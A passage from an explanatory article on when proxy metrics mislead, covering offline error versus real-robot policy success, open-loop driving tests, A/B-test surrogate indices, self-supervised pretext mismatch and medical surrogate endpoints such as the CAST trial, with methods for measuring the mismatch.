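| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 |
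| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 |
| Underlying vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 |

Ordinary error was an excellent guide to how long to train, but when the amount of data varied, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. Across all 27 policies, its correlation with success was −0.61 (approximate 95% interval −0.80 to −0.30), and the policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 points below that of the best policy. The new measure had a correlation of −0.87 (roughly −0.94 to −0.73), and using it to choose a policy would have identified the best one, both overall and within every group.

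The evidence from real robots is weaker. Huang and colleagues ran eight comparisons of four policies each, and the new measure ranked the policies better than ordinary error in five, equally well in two and worse in one. It led to a better choice of policy in only two comparisons. A random ranking of four policies is exactly right one time in 24, so any single correlation is weak evidence. The results were less consistent on the two tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, since a policy could score badly there simply because it had learned another person's style.

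### Failures that demonstrations never contain

Cowling tested four kinds of policy on a real robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. He trained them on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared 82 checkpoints over 930 attempts. To put the policies on a similar scale, he measured action error, the average difference between the joint positions a policy commands and those in held-out demonstrations.

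The table shows the rank correlation between action error and success. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings without the pause before the operator starts moving.

| Policy | Checkpoints | All checkpoints | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | 0.28 |
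| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause removed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | 0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause included | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The correlations in the third column, which are strongest for ACT, are about the size that the number of demonstrations alone would produce, since more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, no correlation differed clearly from zero. However, most checkpoints had only ten attempts, and their action errors were often very similar, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect.

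Offline error was a worse guide when comparing different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success rate across the five policies was +0.90, so policies with lower error generally succeeded less often. Diffusion Policy with the pause included had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this reversal comes from how Cowling measured error. ACT was scored over 100 future steps and Diffusion Policy over only 24, and errors grow with time.

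The main cause was that some arms never moved. This happened in 96% of attempts by Diffusion Policy trained on data that included the initial pause, and in 47% of those by SmolVLA. The held-out demonstrations contained no such failures because the operator always moved eventually, but they did contain the initial pause, during which staying still was the correct action. Removing the pause from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, but the offline scores did not predict an improvement of this size.

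Action error predicted success much better among attempts in which the arm moved. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost the same error over the same number of steps (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 71% and 73% of those attempts. Over all attempts, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% and π0.5 in 73%. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, the correlation between error and success once the arm had moved was −0.81.

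Cowling also found a mismatch between two offline measures. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise from corrupted copies of demonstrated actions, and their loss measures how well they do this at every level of noise. During training, validation loss rose to between 2 and 5.3 times its value at the first checkpoint, while the error in the actions the policies finally produced stayed roughly level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its training. The robot tests covered only final checkpoints, so they do not show whether success improved as action error fell.

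The study used one task and one arm, and the room was dimmer than when Cowling recorded the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy with the pause included started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light with the same checkpoints. The dimmer light therefore explains some of the failures to start.

### Driving on recordings and driving in traffic

Developers of self-driving cars often compare a model's steering with a human driver's on recorded trips. In this open-loop test, the next image always comes from the human's position, whatever the model does. Suppose a model steers slightly to the right, enough to move the car 10 centimetres off course every second. The open-loop error stays small because each image puts the car back on the human's path. In a closed-loop test, where the model drives the car, it would be a metre off course after ten seconds, in a position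 that the human drivers rarely reached.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. For example, a model that is off by half a degree on every image has the same average error as one that is perfect on 99 images in 100 and off by 50 degrees on the other. The second might drive well until it swerves at a junction. Mean squared error would distinguish them, at 0.25 and 25. The paper also found that a suitable error measure and better-chosen validation data could make offline results a much better guide to driving quality.

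Many driving systems have a separate model that predicts where other road users will go, and a planner that uses its predictions. The usual proxy for the model's quality is average displacement error, the average distance between predicted and actual positions. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran and colleagues (2023) compared this error on recorded data with how well a car drove when its planner used the predictions. They found no significant correlation, and the trend was for higher error to accompany better driving. Counting only the closest of several predictions made the error a better indicator of driving performance, but a large gap between the two remained.

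More accurate predictions on recorded data may not improve driving, partly because the planner's actions affect the traffic. If a cautious prediction makes the car slow down, the driver behind may change lanes, even though that driver did not do so in the recording. The importance of an error also depends on the situation. A one-metre error matters little for a car in a distant lane but a great deal for a pedestrian about to step into the road.

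*Measuring What Matters* (2025) adjusts its measure of prediction quality to the situation. A classifier rates how critical the scene is, and that rating determines how much weight to give to accuracy and how much to the range of possible movements the model predicts. A wide range can be useful at a junction, where a planner needs to prepare for a car either turning or going straight. The measure correlated more strongly with driving performance than conventional measures did.

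*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that it is unclear whether current offline tests reflect performance on the road, and that earlier research rarely compared the two outside simplified settings. Closed-loop tests in a simulator avoid the problem of fixed recordings, but their accuracy still depends on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

### Models that never reach a live test

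Companies usually run live tests only on models that have already done well offline. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) reports that developers at Airbnb regarded an offline NDCG gain of 0.3% as a promising sign that a live test would find a significant increase in bookings. Making the existing network 50% larger typically raised NDCG by only 0.05–0.1%. Testing only the models with large offline gains weakens the observed correlation between offline and live gains, as in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, even if the proxy works well across all candidates.

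This may have contributed to the low correlation at Booking.com. The study cannot show how well offline scores identified bad models, because a company rarely learns how its rejected models would have performed. Studies that find good agreement have the same gap. Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 114 pairs to allow for bias in which pairs Amazon had tested, but resampling cannot provide results for models that never reached customers.

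At OTTO, by contrast, Wilm and Normann deliberately gave users settings with different offline scores, including some that scored worse on a particular measure. The two robot studies from 2026 also tested sets of policies chosen to include both weak and strong ones, so the removal of weak candidates cannot explain why ordinary error was a poor guide in several of their comparisons.

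## How can a mismatch be found and measured?

Developers can look for a mismatch by measuring the proxy and the target on the same set of models. The calculation is simple, but the choice of models and measurement noise can make a proxy look much better or worse than it is.

### A procedure

1. Name the proxy and the target exactly, including the data and the number of trials behind each score.
2. Collect models that differ on the proxy and resemble the ones that developers will later choose between.
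3. Measure both quantities for every model. Repeat the target measurement with several random seeds, and train each model with several seeds if that is affordable.
4. Plot the target against the proxy, with error bars and a different colour for each task or training run. A plot can reveal clusters, plateaus and reversals that a single number hides.
5. Calculate the rank correlation and its 95% interval. A correlation of 0.6 has an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.89 with ten independent models, and 0.31 to 0.79 with 30.
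6. Calculate the selection loss, which is the target score of the best model minus that of the model with the best proxy score.

### Selection loss

The selection loss can matter more than the correlation because a developer usually deploys only one model. Suppose ten models have success rates from 50% to 95%, in steps of five points. Proxy 1 gives the worst model the best score but ranks the other nine correctly. Proxy 2 gives the best model the best score but ranks the other nine in reverse order. Proxy 1 has the higher rank correlation with success rate, but a developer who deploys its top-scoring model gets a 50% success rate instead of the 95% they would get with proxy 2.

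| | Rank correlation | Success rate of the chosen model | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 | 0.45 | 50% | 45 points |
| Proxy 2 | −0.45 | 95% | 0 points |

Choosing at random would lose 22.5 points on average, so proxy 1 is worse than no proxy, despite its positive correlation. Similarly, in the study of 27 robot policies, those with lower error generally succeeded more often, but the one with the lowest error was far from the best. Conversely, the nine matched reward models in *RewardBench 2* had a negative correlation, but their results were so close that a bad choice would have made little difference.

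Noise tends to exaggerate the selection loss. If ten models are equally good and each measured success rate has a standard error of 3 points, the highest measured rate will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The selection loss will then appear to be about 4.6 points when it is really zero. Developers can avoid this by using half of the test runs to identify the best model and the other half to compare it with the chosen one. The estimate may then be slightly too low, because the first half may identify the wrong model. The selection loss also depends on just two models, so it is worth repeating the calculation on many random subsets of the models.

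### How a correlation can mislead

The correlation between proxy and target scores depends on how widely the models' proxy scores vary. Suppose we measure both scores in standard deviations and their correlation is 0.8. The target score is then 0.8 times the proxy score plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 0.6 (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). If a developer compares only candidates whose proxy scores have one fifth of the original spread, the standard deviation of the part that follows the proxy falls to 0.8/5 = 0.16, while that of the unrelated part stays at 0.6. The target score's standard deviation is then √(0.16² + 0.6²) = 0.62, so the correlation falls to 0.16/0.62, or about 0.26.

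Statisticians call this range restriction. An extra unit of proxy still comes with 0.8 extra units of target on average, so the slope is better than the correlation for comparing sets of models with different spreads. But the lower correlation is the relevant one for a developer choosing among the similar candidates.

Pooling can have the opposite effect. Suppose three models have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 on a hard task and target scores of 20, 22 and 20. On an easy task, their proxy scores are 7, 8 and 9 and their target scores are 80, 82 and 80. The correlation is 0.96 across all six results but zero within each task. The proxy shows which task is easier but doesn't help developers choose a model. Any other factor that affects both scores can also inflate the pooled correlation. In Cowling's robot study, for example, differences in the number of demonstrations could account for most of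 the correlation between error and success. Developers should therefore calculate the correlation within each group as well.

Noise in the measured target can hide a real relationship between the proxy and the target. Suppose the true success rates of some policies have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy. If a developer tests each policy 20 times and about half the attempts succeed, each measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points. The variance of the noise is then five times the true variance, and the expected correlation between the proxy and the measured rates is 0.8/√(1 + 5) = 0.33. With 500 attempts per policy, it would be 0.73.

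Noise that affects both the proxy and target measurements can also create a correlation between them. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with simulated A/B tests in which the true effects on the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.2. The noise in the two measurements has twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7. The expected correlation between the measured effects is therefore (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/(1 + 2) = 0.53.

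*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check for this problem by randomly reshuffling users between the two groups of each past test. This removes any true effect, so any correlation that remains between the proxy and the target must come from shared noise. The paper's remedy is to split each test in two and measure the proxy on one half and the target on the other. The same remedy works when a model's proxy and target scores come from one small test set, since a model that happens to suit those examples will do well on both.

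### What each design can establish

The procedure above can use several kinds of models, and each kind answers a different question.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A population of separately trained models | Whether the proxy helps to choose between models of that kind | Whether improving the proxy would improve the target |
| Checkpoints of one training run | Whether the target keeps improving along with the proxy, and when to stop | Whether another run would behave the same way |
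| An intervention that moves the proxy, with a matched control | Whether moving the proxy in this way changes the target | Whether moving it in another way would have the same effect |
| A search for models with equal proxy scores and different target scores | That a good proxy score does not guarantee a good result | How often ordinary training produces such models |

Checkpoints are easy to collect, but those from one run are not independent, as the 2026 study of planning illustrated. Developers should therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole runs instead of single checkpoints.

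An intervention is the most useful study design for deciding whether to spend more effort on the proxy. Its control should differ only in the proxy, like the agents that Che and colleagues trained on unrelated observations.

A search, like the adversarial test on cartpole, gives a minimum for how much the target can vary at a given proxy score. If it finds no mismatch, a better search still might.

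### Measures for self-supervised learning

In *Don't miss the mismatch*, Stuhr and Brauer (2022) developed checkpoint-based measures of mismatch for self-supervised learning. In this kind of learning, a model first learns a pretext task whose labels come from the data itself, such as predicting how far an image is rotated. Developers then use the model's internal representation of each image for a target task, such as naming the object in it. For each of many checkpoints, Stuhr and Brauer trained a new, small classifier on the representations and recorded its best result.

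Let pᵢ be the pretext error and tᵢ the target error at checkpoint i. The main measures are:

- The metrics mismatch, M3, is tᵢ − pᵢ. It requires two errors on the same scale, and its average over training is called MM3.
- The soft metrics mismatch, SM3, is tᵢ minus the lowest target error up to that point. Its value when the pretext task has converged is called cSM3.
- The objective function mismatch, OFM, applies the SM3 calculation to the target loss. It expresses the result as a percentage of the most that the target loss improved from its value with an untrained pretext model.

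This table applies the first two measures to invented numbers.

| Checkpoint | Pretext error (%) | Target error (%) | M3 | SM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75 | 60 | −15 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 | 17 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 46 | 26 | 6 |

If the pretext task has converged at checkpoint 4, cSM3 is 6, so a developer who trained to convergence would lose six points of accuracy. If the target loss followed the same pattern, the OFM would be 6/(60 − 40) = 30%, meaning that the model had lost 30% of its gain on the target. M3 is harder to interpret because it can rise while both errors fall. It rises from −5 to 5 between checkpoints 1 and 2 because the pretext error falls faster than the target error.

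In many experiments with small photographs and images of tissue, training to convergence lowered accuracy by between about 0.1 and 5 points. Some drops were far larger on 3dshapes, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. A model trained to predict rotation lost 60 points on naming an object's colour and 57 on naming the floor's colour, but only 0.2 on the object's shape and 0.5 on its orientation. Predicting rotation does not require colour, so the model discarded colour information as it trained.

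Changing the pretext task can remove a mismatch of this kind. In contrastive learning, a model learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Training to convergence lowered performance on object colour by 6.5 points when the alterations included random colour changes, but did not lower it when those changes were left out. Larger representations also tended to reduce the mismatch, though with exceptions.

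SM3 cannot be negative, so random fluctuations in the target count as mismatch. Stuhr and Brauer reduce this problem by averaging five runs before calculating SM3, but some results remain uncertain. For a larger network trained on rotation, the loss on photographs was 4.0 points, with a range of 0.4 to 5.7. SM3 also misses plateaus because it stays at zero if the target stops improving while the pretext task continues to improve.

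### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumour, because the outcome they care about takes years to observe. *Informed decision‐making* sets out a strict definition of a surrogate endpoint that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. A valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. His main criterion is that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing the treatment adds nothing to our estimate of the patient's risk. This assumes that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that even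 a surrogate that meets the criterion may not cause the outcome, because the criterion does not account for factors that affect both.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so the trial tested whether suppressing those beats would save lives. Doctors first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and the extra beats were suppressed in 75% of them. Doctors then randomly assigned the patients whose beats were suppressed to stay on a drug or take a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of those taking encainide or flecainide (56 of 730) died over an average of ten months, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo (22 of 725).

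*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* illustrates the surrogate paradox with an antiarrhythmic drug. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Less extreme failures are also possible. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions: whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The paper compares two surrogates in breast cancer. The last column shows how much of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate.

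| Surrogate | Outcome | Link across patients | Share explained across trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery | Event-free survival | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 3% (0–25%), 12 trials |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | Correlation 0.90 | 85% (67–100%), 8 trials |

Patients with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the rate of later events, such as relapse, seen in other patients. Yet treatments that left more patients cancer-free at surgery did not predictably improve event-free survival. Buyse and colleagues give three possible reasons. Patients with milder disease may do well on both measures whatever the treatment, a treatment may affect survival in ways other than clearing the cancer before surgery, and doctors may treat patients more aggressively if cancer remains at surgery.

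Surrogates can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effect on time without progression explained 98% of the variation in their effect on survival across 10 early trials, but only 46% across 22 trials in a more recent analysis. Patients in the early trials had few other treatments available once their disease progressed.

The distinction between patients and trials also applies to machine learning. A correlation across models does not show what happens to the target when developers improve one model's proxy score. To find out, they can correlate changes in the proxy with changes in the target across many separate improvements, as the Booking.com study did.

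### Surrogates in online experiments

Companies that run A/B tests often care about effects over months but can wait only a few weeks. One solution is a surrogate index. Analysts use past data to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term measures, then compare the average prediction for the two groups in the test. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, nothing that affects the results also affects who gets the treatment, apart from characteristics the analysts have recorded.
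- Surrogacy: the treatment gives no information about the long-term outcome beyond what the short-term measures and those characteristics already give.
- Comparability: the short-term measures predict the outcome in the same way in the past data as in the experiment.

Hidden differences between users can bias the index. Suppose people with plenty of free time watch ten hours of video this week and ten hours in a week next year, while busy people watch two hours each time. An index fitted to this data will predict an extra hour next year for every extra hour now. If a new autoplay feature adds an hour this week and the effect then fades, the index will wrongly predict a lasting gain. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this bias can occur even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the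 short-term measures.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple index on 200 A/B tests at Netflix with 1,098 test arms. The index used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days. Launch decisions based on the index agreed with decisions based on all 63 days of data about 95% of the time. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% also qualified for launch on the full data, and the index found 65% of all the changes that qualified.

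The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the three figures together imply that only about 10% of the arms qualified for launch. A company that never launched anything would therefore have agreed with the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, so the two measurements share some noise. However, the index never favoured a change that had a significantly negative effect over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster tests are worth the missed launches, because a company would need to run only about 50% more tests to make up for them. This assumes that the ideas in the extra tests are equally good.

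The 26 experts at an industry workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. They listed exceptions, such as changes to content quality. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, for example, users at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the control group. The experts also noted that there is little public evidence on how effects change over time.

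Tripuraneni and colleagues use past tests to choose the proxy itself. They define its quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the target, which equals

(correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test, because noise variance falls as the number of users rises. Here are two invented proxies:

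| | Correlation between true effects | Noise variance ÷ true variance, small test | Quality, small test | Quality with 100 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 3 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Proxy 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Researchers combined three proxies using data from 307 past tests of a recommendation system, with weights that depended on the size of each test. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy and 0.28 for an earlier method of combining proxies. The method assumes that the new test comes from the same population as the past ones, so it may fail for an unusual change.

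### When developers can rarely measure the target

If developers can make only a few target measurements, they can use the proxy to choose a shortlist and then measure the target for just those models. In the example of ten models, choosing by proxy 1 alone loses 45 points. Testing the two models with the best proxy 1 scores would reduce the loss to zero, because the second has the best target score of all ten.

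A rare measurement may also be noisy, so it may disagree with the proxy by chance. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using a weighted average of the two measured effects, with more weight on the target in larger tests. In a Netflix programme where the proxy was clicks and the target was plays, the best weights were:

| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
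|---|---|---|
| Under 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Using clicks alone would have given better expected results than using plays alone at every test size in the data, and the weighted average did at least as well as either. But relying only on an imperfect proxy becomes riskier as tests get larger. A change with no effect on the target may still have a small effect on the proxy, and a larger test is more likely to detect it. False launches therefore became more common in Chou's simulations as tests grew. The weights are based on the assumptions that effects are normally distributed and that new tests resemble past ones, though the main results also held in simulations with more extreme effects.

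Developers should save some measurements of the target so they can recheck the proxy when their methods change. One workshop participant described a company that finds that user activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days. If the company then sends a notification every 7 days, it may raise 7-day activity without affecting 60-day activity.

Some of those measurements should be of models with poor proxy scores. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually end harmful tests early, which leaves them with less evidence on whether a proxy identifies bad changes than on whether it identifies good ones. Developers who test models in a simulator can get this evidence without harming users, by occasionally measuring the target for a few randomly chosen models that they would otherwise reject.
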